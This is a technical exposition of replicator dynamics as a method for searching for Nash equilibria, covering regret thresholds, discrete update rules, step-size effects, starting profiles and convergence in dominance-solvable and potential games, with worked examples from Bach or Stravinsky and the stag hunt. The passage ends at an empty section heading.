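# Replicator dynamics as a method for finding Nash equilibria: non-convergence and stopping on a regret threshold

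## Games, regret and the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics are a rule for changing the probabilities with which players choose their strategies in a game. The rule raises the probability of each strategy that earns more than the player's current average and lowers the probability of each that earns less. Mathematicians introduced it in 1978 as a model of natural selection. Game theorists and computer scientists now also use it to look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a run settles down, it does so at an equilibrium, given a mild condition on its starting point, but in many games runs cycle or drift and never settle. Users therefore stop a run once no player could gain much by deviating, or after a fixed number of steps, and use the combination it has reached.

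### A game and its equilibria

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses the example "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people each choose a concert. Both would rather go together than apart, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

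| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. A profile is one mixed strategy for each player. Here, a profile is determined by the probability x that the row player chooses Bach and the probability y that the column player does. The players randomise independently, so the row player's expected payoff is 3xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y) and the column player's is 2xy + 3(1 − x)(1 − y).

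At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If the column player chooses Bach with probability y, the row player expects 3y from Bach and 2(1 − y) from Stravinsky, and so is willing to mix only when y = 2/5. The same calculation for the column player gives x = 3/5, where x is the probability that the row player chooses Bach. The game therefore has three equilibria: both players choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or they mix with probabilities (3/5, 2/5). At the mixed equilibrium each player expects 6/5, which is less than the 2 that the worse-off player gets at either of the others.

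### Regret at a profile

Most profiles are not equilibria, and regret measures how far each player is from being content. Write σ for a profile, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Player i's regret is the most that i could gain by switching alone:

regretᵢ(σ) = maxₛ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

The maximum runs over pure strategies s only. Including mixed strategies would not change it, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn and so cannot earn more than the best of them. For the same reason, regret is never negative.

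At the even profile, x = y = 1/2, the row player earns 1.5 from Bach, 1 from Stravinsky and 1.25 from the even mixture, so the row player's regret is 0.25. The column player's regret is also 0.25, with the payoffs from the two concerts swapped. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε, so the even profile is a 0.25-equilibrium.

Papers differ in how they combine the players' regrets into one number for the profile. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) uses their sum, the total regret, while Wellman and colleagues use the largest. Both numbers are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, but a threshold λ is stricter when applied to the total. Since no regret is negative, a total of at most λ means that each player's regret is at most λ, so the profile is a λ-equilibrium. The converse does not hold, because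 n players with regrets of at most λ can have a total as large as nλ. With λ = 0.25, the even profile reaches this bound, since both players have a regret of 0.25 and the total is 0.5. A program that checks the largest regret would accept this profile, while one that checks the total would continue.

### The replicator equation

The equation is easiest to derive in its original setting, a single large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a game in which both sides have the same strategies and payoffs. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, started from exponential growth. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals that use strategy i, and let that number grow at a rate rᵢ, so that dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ. The whole population N then grows at the average rate r̄, in which each strategy counts according to its share. Differentiating the share xᵢ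 = nᵢ/N gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The last step is to let payoff stand for growth rate. If A is the payoff matrix, strategy i earns (Ax)ᵢ against the current population, the population average is x·Ax, and the result is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

The factor xᵢ appears because growth is per user, so a strategy with few users adds few new ones even when its payoff is high. The bracket is the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff, and the strategy's share rises when this difference is positive and falls when it is negative. Subtracting the average also keeps the shares summing to one, since the gains of strategies above the average exactly match the losses of those below it.

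A game with distinct roles needs one population per player. Each player's probabilities follow the same rule, with payoffs that now depend on what the other players are doing:

dσᵢ(s)/dt = σᵢ(s) [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

Here σᵢ(s) is the probability that player i gives to pure strategy s. It need not describe a population. Taylor and Jonker already noted that the state could stand for the shares of fixed types or for the frequencies with which individuals mix, and that their mathematics was the same in both cases. Sorin (2020), in *Replicator Dynamics*, likewise treats each population's composition as one player's mixed strategy, which is the interpretation an equilibrium search needs.

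For Bach or Stravinsky the equations reduce to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

At the even profile, x rises at a rate of 0.125 and y falls at the same rate, so each player shifts toward their own favourite.

The equilibria a run can find depend on whether it uses one population or two. A single population can play Bach or Stravinsky if the strategies are relabelled "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", which makes the game symmetric. If z is the share that insists on its favourite, the equation is dz/dt = z(1 − z)(3 − 5z), and every run that starts with both strategies present converges to the mixed equilibrium at z = 3/5. The other two equilibria are better for both players, but they require the players to behave differently from each other, so a single population with one common mixture cannot reach them. A search for equilibria of a general game therefore uses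 one population per player.

### Ratios of probabilities

Dividing the equation by σᵢ(s) turns its left side into the rate of change of a logarithm:

d/dt log σᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

Write the same line for another strategy r of the same player and subtract. The average payoff appears in both lines and cancels, which leaves

d/dt log [σᵢ(s)/σᵢ(r)] = uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(r, σ₋ᵢ)

The logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, regardless of the payoffs of the player's other strategies. In the example, the row player's log-odds of Bach against Stravinsky change at the rate 5y − 2. If the column player stayed at y = 1/2, that rate would be 0.5, and after two units of time the odds on Bach would rise from even to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

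Two things follow from this form. A bonus that a player receives regardless of their own choice has no effect on the motion, because it drops out of the difference. And since the log-ratio adds up payoff differences over time, the current mixture depends on the whole history of the run. Sorin gives the explicit solution: at any moment a strategy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of all the payoff it has earned so far, where "earned" means what it would have paid against the other players at each moment. A strategy that has done badly for a long stretch must do well for a comparable stretch before its probability recovers. (The same accumulated payoffs determine a player's cumulative regret, which belongs to a whole run and is not the regret at a profile.)

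### Why every pure profile is a rest point

The support of each player's strategy is fixed from the start of the run. Because of the factor σᵢ(s), a strategy with zero probability has zero rate of change, so it stays at zero however much it would earn. A strategy that is present at the start may become very rare but never disappears in finite time, because the explicit solution multiplies its positive starting probability by an exponential, which is also positive.

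In a pure profile, each player plays one strategy with probability one. That strategy earns the player's average payoff, so its probability does not change, and strategies with probability zero stay at zero. Every pure profile is therefore a rest point, a profile that the dynamics leave unchanged, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Suppose the row player goes to Stravinsky and the column player goes to Bach. Both get 0, and either could get 3 by switching. The total regret is 6, the largest possible in this game, but the dynamics never leave this profile.

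More generally, a profile is a rest point when all the strategies in each player's support earn the same payoff. Sorin describes the rest points as the equilibria of all the smaller games that result from deleting some of the players' strategies. Bach or Stravinsky has five rest points, the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium, but only three are equilibria of the full game. A rest point where every pure strategy has positive probability must be an equilibrium, because there is no unused strategy that could be a better reply.

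A search should therefore begin from an interior start, meaning a profile in which every pure strategy has positive probability. Wang and Wellman begin from the uniform distribution. Slow movement is also an unreliable stopping test. Near the profile where the two players sit in the wrong halls, x and y barely change because the better strategies are still rare, yet total regret is close to 6. Regret avoids this problem because its maximum covers every pure strategy, including those with probability zero.

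### What follows if a run converges

If a run from an interior start converges to a profile q, then q is a Nash equilibrium. Such a run therefore cannot converge to a non-equilibrium rest point, which would be a serious defect in a search method.

Suppose that the limit q is not an equilibrium. Then some player i has a pure strategy s that earns 2δ more than i's average at q, for some δ > 0. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile, so from some time T onward the run is close enough to q that s earns at least δ more than the average. By the logarithmic form of the equation, log σᵢ(s) then rises at a rate of at least δ. The start was interior, so σᵢ(s) is positive at time T and its logarithm is finite. The logarithm therefore eventually exceeds zero, which would make the probability σᵢ(s) greater than one. This is impossible, so q must be an equilibrium.

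The same argument limits how long a run can stay near a profile that is not an equilibrium. If the neglected strategy has probability p when the run arrives and keeps an advantage of δ over the average, the run must leave within log(1/p)/δ units of time. Near the wrong-halls profile the advantage is close to 3, so a rare strategy grows about twentyfold per unit of time and the run leaves quickly. With p = 0.001 and an advantage of only 0.05, the bound is 138 units, but the regret this strategy causes during that time is small.

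*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) includes this result for a single population as part of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) contains a version for any finite game with one population per player. It also contains a slightly stronger statement, that q is an equilibrium if, for every distance, however small, some interior run stays within that distance of q for ever, even if none of these runs converges to q.

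The theorem applies only to runs that converge, and its proof gives no reason to expect that any particular run will. Hofbauer and Sigmund point to versions of rock-scissors-paper in which every interior run, except the one that begins exactly at the equilibrium, moves out toward the boundary and keeps circulating there. The theorem still holds in those games, but that exception is the only interior run it applies to.

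It also doesn't determine which equilibrium a convergent run will reach, or whether that equilibrium will give the players good payoffs. From the even start in Bach or Stravinsky, y stays equal to 1 − x and the run converges to (3/5, 2/5), while each player's expected payoff falls from 1.25 to 1.2. If the row player starts at x = 0.51 instead, the run ends with both players choosing Bach.

### From animal contests to equilibrium search

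In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings, and tabulated the average payoffs. Against Hawks, the aggressive "Hawk" strategy averages −19.5, while "Mouse", which retreats at the first dangerous move, averages 19.5. They concluded that selection would favour Mouse in a population of Hawks. They used comparisons of this kind to define an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare mutant can outperform once most of the population has adopted it. They described the direction of change in words but gave no equation for it.

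Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation five years later, after observing that nobody had systematically connected the stability concept to a dynamic. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the same differential equation had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks. They also note that John Nash had sketched a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, with populations in place of players, in an unpublished part of his thesis. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) lists uses in computer science, economics, behavioural ecology and epidemiology.

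Biologists use the replicator equation to model how a population changes under selection. To solve a game, one can instead invent a population, simulate selection on it, and treat the result as a candidate equilibrium. This simple adaptive process is attractive because exact equilibria are hard to compute in general. When it converges, the theorem on limits gives some reason to trust the answer.

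Work on simulated markets brought the two uses together. Wellman and colleagues trace part of this history to a group at IBM that, around 2002, studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. The group estimated payoffs by simulation, much as Maynard Smith and Price had done for animal fights, then looked for equilibria and applied replicator dynamics to the resulting games. Other researchers had meanwhile found formal links between the dynamics and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In 2023 Wang and Wellman described replicator dynamics as a commonly used heuristic for equilibrium search. The method appeals partly because an update needs only the payoff of each pure strategy against the current profile. Those payoffs also give every player's regret, so a program can measure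 how far it is from equilibrium with almost no extra computation.

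## Running the update on a computer

The replicator equation describes continuous change, and a computer approximates it by taking short steps. In each step, the program computes the payoff of each pure strategy against the current profile, subtracts the player's current average payoff from each, and uses the differences to rescale the probabilities. The step size α is how much time in the equation one step covers, so ten steps with α = 0.1 cover one unit of time.

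A game with a single population needs less arithmetic. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Stag earns 4 against stag and 0 against hare, while hare earns 3 against stag and 2 against hare. If a share p of the population hunts stag, then stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. At p = 1/2, stag earns 2 and hare earns 2.5. The population average is 2.25, so stag is 0.25 below average and hare is 0.25 above.

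### The linear and exponential updates

Wellman and colleagues rescale with what is simply Euler's method for the replicator equation:

σᵢ(s) ← σᵢ(s) [1 + α(uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ))]

With α = 0.1, this linear update multiplies stag's share by 0.975 and hare's by 1.025, so p moves from 0.5 to 0.4875. The new probabilities sum to one for any α, because the sum of σᵢ(s)uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) over all strategies is the average payoff, so the gains and losses cancel.

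The exponential update, also known as multiplicative weights, is

σᵢ(s) ← σᵢ(s) exp(α uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σᵣ σᵢ(r) exp(α uᵢ(r, σ₋ᵢ))

The division makes the probabilities sum to one. It also makes subtracting the average payoff unnecessary, because a constant added to all of a player's payoffs cancels between the numerator and denominator. In the stag hunt, the first step gives p = 0.487503, which differs from the linear result by about three millionths.

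Both updates approach the differential equation as α shrinks. For the linear update, the change in σᵢ(s) divided by α equals the right side of the equation for every α. For the exponential update, exp(αu) is close to 1 + αu when α is small, and the sum in the denominator is close to 1 plus α times the average payoff. Their ratio is therefore 1 + α(uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)) plus an error of order α². A run that covers a fixed time T takes T/α steps, each with an error of order α², so its total error is of order α. Halving α roughly halves the total error but doubles the number of steps.

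That holds for a fixed T. Over a long run the errors can build up, and in games where continuous runs circle an equilibrium, they make the discrete run drift outward. Sorin shows a related trade-off for cumulative regret under the exponential update. One part of the regret bound is also present in continuous time and shrinks as α grows. The other part comes from the discrete steps and, for a fixed α, grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a run of n steps, setting α to 1/√n balances the two.

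In exact arithmetic the exponential update never makes a probability zero, but a computer can round one to zero, because the smallest positive double-precision number is about 10⁻³²⁴. The probability then stays at zero. In the stag hunt with α = 0.1, the probability of stag would round to zero after roughly 3,700 steps. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem, and the update then simply adds α times the latest payoffs to them.

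### Dividing by the average payoff

Some programs use a rule with no explicit step size, multiplying each strategy's probability by its payoff and dividing by the average payoff. *Nashpy Documentation* (Knight, 2025) gives this rule for the discrete replicator function in Nashpy, a Python library for two-player games. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) uses it to search for equilibria.

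The rule does have a step size, but a hidden one. Writing u for a strategy's payoff and ū for the average,

u/ū = 1 + (u − ū)/ū

which is the linear update with α = 1/ū. In one of Knight's examples the first strategy starts with a share of 0.2 and earns 2.2 while the average is 1.72, so its share rises to 0.256 in one step. The hidden α is 0.58. In the stag hunt it would be 0.44, and p would fall from 0.5 to 0.444 at once.

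Adding a constant c to every payoff doesn't change the incentives, but it changes the hidden step size to 1/(ū + c). For example, adding 7.75 to the stag-hunt payoffs lowers the initial step size to 0.1. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's code includes an adjustable offset for this purpose. The rule also requires non-negative payoffs, because a negative average would make it penalize strategies that do better than average. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman therefore rescale every game so that its lowest payoff is 10⁻⁵ and its highest is 1,000, a range they call somewhat arbitrary. Using a standard range also makes it easier to reuse settings across games.

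### Step size and payoff scale

In the linear and exponential updates, α appears only multiplied by payoffs, so a game with payoffs in cents needs an α one hundred times smaller than the same game in dollars. It is simplest to rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before choosing α. This rescales regret by the same factor, so any regret threshold has to change too.

The linear update can produce negative probabilities when α is too large. A strategy's new probability is negative exactly when α times its payoff's shortfall below the average exceeds 1. Wang and Wellman guard against this by following each step with a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest probability distribution. If no entry is negative, the projection changes nothing, because the entries already sum to one. Otherwise it subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets any negative results to zero. For example,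 it turns (0.7, 0.4, −0.1) into (0.65, 0.35, 0).

No shortfall can exceed the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, so a program never needs the projection if α times that difference is at most 1. A particular game may allow a larger α. In the stag hunt, stag's shortfall approaches 2 when almost everyone hunts hare, so any α up to 0.5 works without the projection. With α = 1, the share hunting stag goes from 0.5 to 0.375, then to 0.170, then to −0.040, which the projection replaces with zero.

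Deleting stag does no harm here, because it was dying out anyway. In another game, the deleted strategy might have become profitable again later. The run is also no longer interior, so it may converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. Unless the program deliberately sets a minimum for the probabilities, an active projection suggests that α is too large.

The exponential update cannot produce a negative probability, but it can overshoot. The single-population version of Bach or Stravinsky has a mixed equilibrium at z = 3/5, and near it, one step of either update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 − 1.2α. With α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 12% per step. Above α = 5/6, the run jumps from one side of the equilibrium to the other. Above α = 5/3, each jump is longer than the last, so the run moves away from the equilibrium, even though every continuous run converges to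 it. If the payoffs were 300 and 200 instead of 3 and 2, the 5/3 limit would fall to 1/60.

Larger steps can produce chaos instead of a back-and-forth cycle. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three discrete models in a family of congestion games, where the payoff from a choice falls as more players make it. The replicator equation converges in all of these games. A biological model of competition within a species also converged for every parameter value. A model in which players imitate others with higher payoffs could be stable, unstable or chaotic when steps were large, depending on where the equilibrium lay. The exponential update became chaotic almost inevitably as the step size grew. Chaos here means Li-Yorke chaos, in which runs from many different starts keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating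 again.

*The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) has a similar result for all symmetric two-strategy games in which players do better by choosing differently from each other, including the concert example above. For each such game, there is a rule for revising strategies that becomes chaotic once the time step is long enough.

None of this is an argument against small steps, but when a run jumps about erratically, the cause may be too large a step size rather than the game itself. A simple test is to repeat the run with α divided by ten, though this takes about ten times as many steps.

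### Simultaneous or one-after-another updates

With more than one population, the update can be simultaneous or sequential. A simultaneous update computes every player's new strategy from the same old profile, while a sequential one uses the first player's new strategy when updating the second. Wang and Wellman's listing loops over the players and overwrites each strategy in turn. Read literally, that is a sequential update, although their formula refers only to "the current profile" and would fit either.

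The difference is of order α² per step, but it can change where a run ends. In the two-population version of Bach or Stravinsky, a simultaneous linear update with α = 0.1 takes the even profile, x = y = 1/2, to x = 0.5125 and y = 0.4875. These sum to one, so the run stays on the line y = 1 − x and moves toward the mixed equilibrium, as the continuous run does. If the row player moves first, the column player responds to x = 0.5125 and moves only to y = 0.4891. The sum is then slightly above one, later steps widen the gap, and both players end up at Bach. If the column player moves first, both end up at Stravinsky.

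Simultaneous updates treat the players alike. They also match the differential equation more closely, because all players change at the same moment in that equation. To update simultaneously, a program computes every player's payoffs before it changes any strategy. Even then, a deviation from the line y = 1 − x in the example grows by about 12% per step near the mixed equilibrium, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ could carry the run away after about 300 steps. Well before then, the run will have come close enough to the equilibrium to meet any ordinary regret threshold.

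### The starting profile

The uniform distribution is a natural default because it is an interior start, gives every strategy equal weight and makes the run reproducible. Nashpy uses it when the caller supplies no start. However, it depends on how the analyst has listed the strategies, since adding a near-copy of one strategy almost doubles the starting weight of that kind of behaviour.

Symmetry causes a more serious problem. Knight sets as an exercise a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if they don't. If p is the share choosing the first option, then dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). At p = 1/2 both options earn 1/2, so regret is zero and p doesn't change. A program that starts there stops before its first step and returns the uniform mixture. This mixture is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A start at 0.51 leads to everyone choosing the first option,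 and a start at 0.49 leads to everyone choosing the second. Both of these outcomes are equilibria with twice the payoff of the uniform mixture, but a search that starts only from the uniform distribution won't find them.

A random start avoids this coincidence with probability one, and recording the random seed keeps the run reproducible. One random start is still only one sample, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman generally restart the dynamics as many as 100 times. They also describe starting from a grid of equally spaced points, which covers the possibilities evenly when there are few strategies. With probabilities in multiples of 0.1, such a grid has 66 points for three strategies and 3,003 for six. Some of those points lie on the boundary and should be moved slightly inward when searching the whole game.

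Neither method guarantees that a search will find every equilibrium. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman show a game in which most starts lead to a few of the equilibria, and warn that replicator dynamics can miss others. No set of starts would reliably lead to an equilibrium that repels almost every nearby run.

### Games with many players

Computing what each strategy would earn takes almost all the time in a step. In a game with n players and k strategies each, that payoff is an average over all kⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the opponents' choices. The largest of the IBM group's games has twenty agents and three strategies, so each payoff at each step requires averaging over 3¹⁹ combinations, or about 1.16 billion.

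If the players are interchangeable, it matters only how many opponents choose each strategy, and not which ones. Nineteen opponents can divide themselves among three strategies in just 210 ways. A heuristic payoff table, which Wellman and colleagues trace to the same IBM group, uses this fact. It has one row for each way of dividing the players among the strategies, with the payoff that each strategy earns in that case. The original version counts all n players. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman count only the n − 1 opponents, which makes the table smaller and the calculation simpler:

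u(s) = Σ_c v_s(c) × (n − 1)!/(c₁! … c_k!) × σ(1)^c₁ … σ(k)^c_k

Here c lists how many opponents choose each strategy, v_s(c) is the payoff to strategy s in that case, and the factorials count the ways individual opponents could produce those numbers.

In the worked example, three players each pick 1, 2 or 3. A player whose number is unique earns that number, two players who pick the same number each lose that number, and if all three pick the same number, they earn nothing. Suppose every player picks 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

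| The two opponents pick | Probability | Payoff from 1 | Payoff from 2 | Payoff from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **0.63** | **−0.50** | **−0.36** |

The average payoff is 0.1 × 0.63 − 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.36 = −0.331. Number 1 is therefore 0.961 above the average, and the other two are 0.169 and 0.029 below it. One linear step with α = 0.1 moves the mixture to (0.1096, 0.4916, 0.3988). Dividing by the average payoff without an offset would fail here because the average is negative, so the best choice would get a negative probability.

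Wiedenbeck and Brinkman report that their methods make equilibrium search about ten thousand times faster in symmetric games with many players. The baseline already used a table of counts, so this speedup is in addition to the one from symmetry. Their methods count only opponents, compute the factorial terms once and store them multiplied into the payoffs, use logarithms so that large games don't overflow the computer's integers, and process the whole table at once on a graphics card. In games with four strategies, their best version computes payoffs for 384 players in less time than the baseline needs for 12.

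Games with many strategies remain difficult. The table grows exponentially in the number of players or the number of strategies, whichever is smaller, so a game with 100 players and six strategies still needs about 92 million rows. Adding strategies also adds dimensions to the search, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman find that any single run is then much less likely to reach an equilibrium.

Like any search with a single population, this one can find only equilibria in which every player uses the same mixture. Using a separate mixture for each role, such as buyer and seller, makes the tables slightly more complicated because players in different roles face different opponents. In a market of ten buyers and ten sellers, a buyer faces nine buyers and ten sellers, while a seller faces ten buyers and nine sellers.

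### A run in which regret rises first

The stag hunt has three equilibria: everyone hunts stag and earns 4, everyone hunts hare and earns 2, or two thirds hunt stag and the average payoff is 8/3. Stag earns more than hare only when p is above 2/3, so a uniform start at p = 1/2 leads to hare. The linear update simplifies to

p ← p − αp(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

With α = 0.1 it gives the run below. The last column is one player's regret, which is hare's payoff minus the average.

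| Step | Share hunting stag | Stag earns | Hare earns | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 2.000 | 2.500 | 2.250 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.4875 | 1.950 | 2.488 | 2.225 | 0.2620 |
| 5 | 0.4278 | 1.711 | 2.428 | 2.121 | 0.3066 |
| 10 | 0.3297 | 1.319 | 2.330 | 1.996 | 0.3333 |
| 15 | 0.2143 | 0.857 | 2.214 | 1.923 | 0.2908 |
| 20 | 0.1107 | 0.443 | 2.111 | 1.926 | 0.1846 |
| 25 | 0.0459 | 0.183 | 2.046 | 1.960 | 0.0854 |
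| 30 | 0.0166 | 0.066 | 2.017 | 1.984 | 0.0323 |
| 35 | 0.0056 | 0.022 | 2.006 | 1.994 | 0.0111 |
| 36 | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 2.005 | 1.996 | 0.0090 |

Regret rises for ten steps, falls below its starting value at step 18, and first drops below 0.01 at step 36. If the test used the two players' total regret, each player's regret would need to be below 0.005, which happens at step 39. The exponential update takes 38 steps to bring one player's regret below 0.01. The differential equation takes 3.68 units of time, equivalent to 36.8 steps, which is between the results for the two updates.

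Regret is the amount by which a player's average payoff falls short of hare's payoff. It equals the probability p of hunting stag times the gap between the two strategies' payoffs, 2 − 3p. As p falls, the gap widens. Early in the run, the gap grows proportionally faster than p falls, so regret rises. Regret peaks at 1/3, when p = 1/3, and then declines because the fall in p outweighs the widening gap.

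The run moves toward an equilibrium from its first step, but a program that stopped when regret increased would stop after one step. The average payoff would not have been a better guide, because it falls from 2.25 to about 1.92 before rising toward 2.

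## Games in which the dynamics reach an equilibrium

The stag hunt run settled on an equilibrium even though its regret rose at first. For some classes of games, one can prove in advance that runs will settle. The proofs below are for the differential equation, and the last part of the section covers fixed-size steps.

### Strictly dominated strategies

Strategy r strictly dominates strategy s if r earns more than s whatever the other players do. A game has only finitely many pure profiles, so r's advantage over s has a smallest value δ > 0. The log-ratio of two strategies' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, so log [σᵢ(s)/σᵢ(r)] falls at a rate of at least δ, and the ratio shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt). σᵢ(s) also shrinks at least that fast, because σᵢ(r) is at most one. If a mixture dominates s, the same argument works with the weighted average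 of the logarithms in place of log σᵢ(r).

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so from an even start the odds of cooperating fall as e^(−t). The probability of cooperating drops below 1% after 4.6 units of time, or about 46 steps with α = 0.1.

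Deleting a strictly dominated strategy can make another strategy strictly dominated in the smaller game. Strict dominance solves a game if repeating these deletions leaves a single profile. Every interior run then converges to that profile, which is the game's only equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, prove this one round of deletion at a time. Once the strategies deleted in earlier rounds are rare enough, payoffs are close to those of the smaller game. The next dominated strategy then earns less than the strategy that dominates it, by at least half the gap between them in the smaller game, and starts to decay.

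A strategy that is deleted in a later round can gain probability at first. Suppose the row player always earns 1 more from up than from down. When the row player plays up, the column player earns 1 from left and 0 from right. When the row player plays down, the column player earns 0 from left and 3 from right. Deletion removes down and then right, leaving only (up, left). From the uniform start, though, right earns more than left until the probability of down falls below 1/4. The probability of left therefore drops from 50% to 37% in the first 1.1 units of time and does not return to 50% until about time 2.4.

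The guarantee doesn't extend to weak dominance, where r is sometimes better than s and never worse. Consider a game in which the column player always earns 1 less from right than from left, while the row player earns 1 more from up than from down against right and the same from both against left. From a uniform start, right dies out so quickly that the log-odds of up against down rise by only log 2 in total, which leaves down with probability 1/3 in the limit. The limit is still an equilibrium, but the row player uses a weakly dominated strategy in it.

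### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function W of the profile records every player's incentives. Whenever one player switches strategy alone, W changes by as much as that player's payoff:

W(s, σ₋ᵢ) − W(r, σ₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(r, σ₋ᵢ)

Games in which all players receive the same payoff are potential games, and so are congestion games, such as drivers choosing among roads. Any other two-player game can be tested using the four cells where two rows and two columns meet. Each step in a circuit of these cells changes one player's strategy, and the test adds up the resulting changes in that player's payoff. The game has a potential exactly when this sum is zero for every choice of two rows and two columns.

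Bach or Stravinsky is an exact potential game. If the players take turns switching concerts, starting from (Bach, Bach), the player who switches gains −3, +3, −2 and then +2, and these gains sum to zero. One potential is 3 when the players meet at either concert, 1 when each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 when each goes alone to the other's favourite.

To see how W changes during a run, add up the effect of each player's changing probabilities:

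dW/dt = Σᵢ Σₛ [dσᵢ(s)/dt] W(s, σ₋ᵢ)

For a given player, W(s, σ₋ᵢ) equals uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) plus a term that does not depend on s. That term drops out because the changes in the player's probabilities sum to zero, and for the same reason one can subtract uᵢ(σ). Substituting the replicator equation then leaves

dW/dt = Σᵢ Σₛ σᵢ(s) [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]²

The inner sum is the variance of player i's payoff across their own strategies, weighted by how often they play each strategy. The potential therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum of the players' payoff variances. It stops rising only when, for each player, all strategies in their support earn the same payoff, which is the condition for a rest point.

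Since W cannot rise for ever, the run must approach the set of rest points. If the rest points are isolated, the run converges to one of them, and from an interior start that limit is an equilibrium. If they form a continuum, the argument shows only that the distance to the set goes to zero, and Sorin says that convergence to a single point needs further proof in general. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) proves convergence to a single point for two classes of games: congestion games with linear costs, and networks in which players play coordination games with their neighbours.

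A rising potential does not imply rising welfare. From the even start in Bach or Stravinsky, the potential W rises from 1.75 to 1.8 while both players' payoffs fall. The potential is still a better measure of progress than regret. When both players follow the stag hunt run from the previous section, one potential is p² + 2(1 − p)². It starts at 0.75 and rises toward 2 at every step, including the ten steps in which regret rises.

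A potential game can have many equilibria, and W alone does not determine which one a run will reach. Panageas and Piliouras show that in their two classes, all starts except a set of measure zero lead to linearly stable equilibria, meaning those from which small deviations do not grow exponentially. Earlier work had shown that if two players randomise at such an equilibrium and one of them fixes on a single strategy from their support, the other must remain indifferent. The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky is therefore not linearly stable, since a column player who knows that the row player will choose Bach is no longer indifferent. A random start will lead to one of the two pure equilibria with probability one.

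They also calculate how often each equilibrium arises in the stag hunt. With the payoffs used above, one population per player and a uniformly random start, the probability that a run ends with both players hunting hare is 0.7364, and the probability that it ends with both hunting stag is 0.2636. If x and y are the players' probabilities of hunting stag, the quantity x²(1 − x)/[y²(1 − y)] stays constant during a run, so the curve x + y = x² + xy + y² separates the starting points that lead to hare from those that lead to stag. The area below the curve is 0.7364. One can therefore predict the outcome from the starting point without running a simulation.

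Random starts sometimes favour the worse equilibrium less strongly. Panageas and Piliouras study a coordination game in which the gap between the best and worst equilibria grows in proportion to a parameter w. When they weight each equilibrium by the share of starts that lead to it, the average outcome is worse than the best by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.21.

### Strict equilibria

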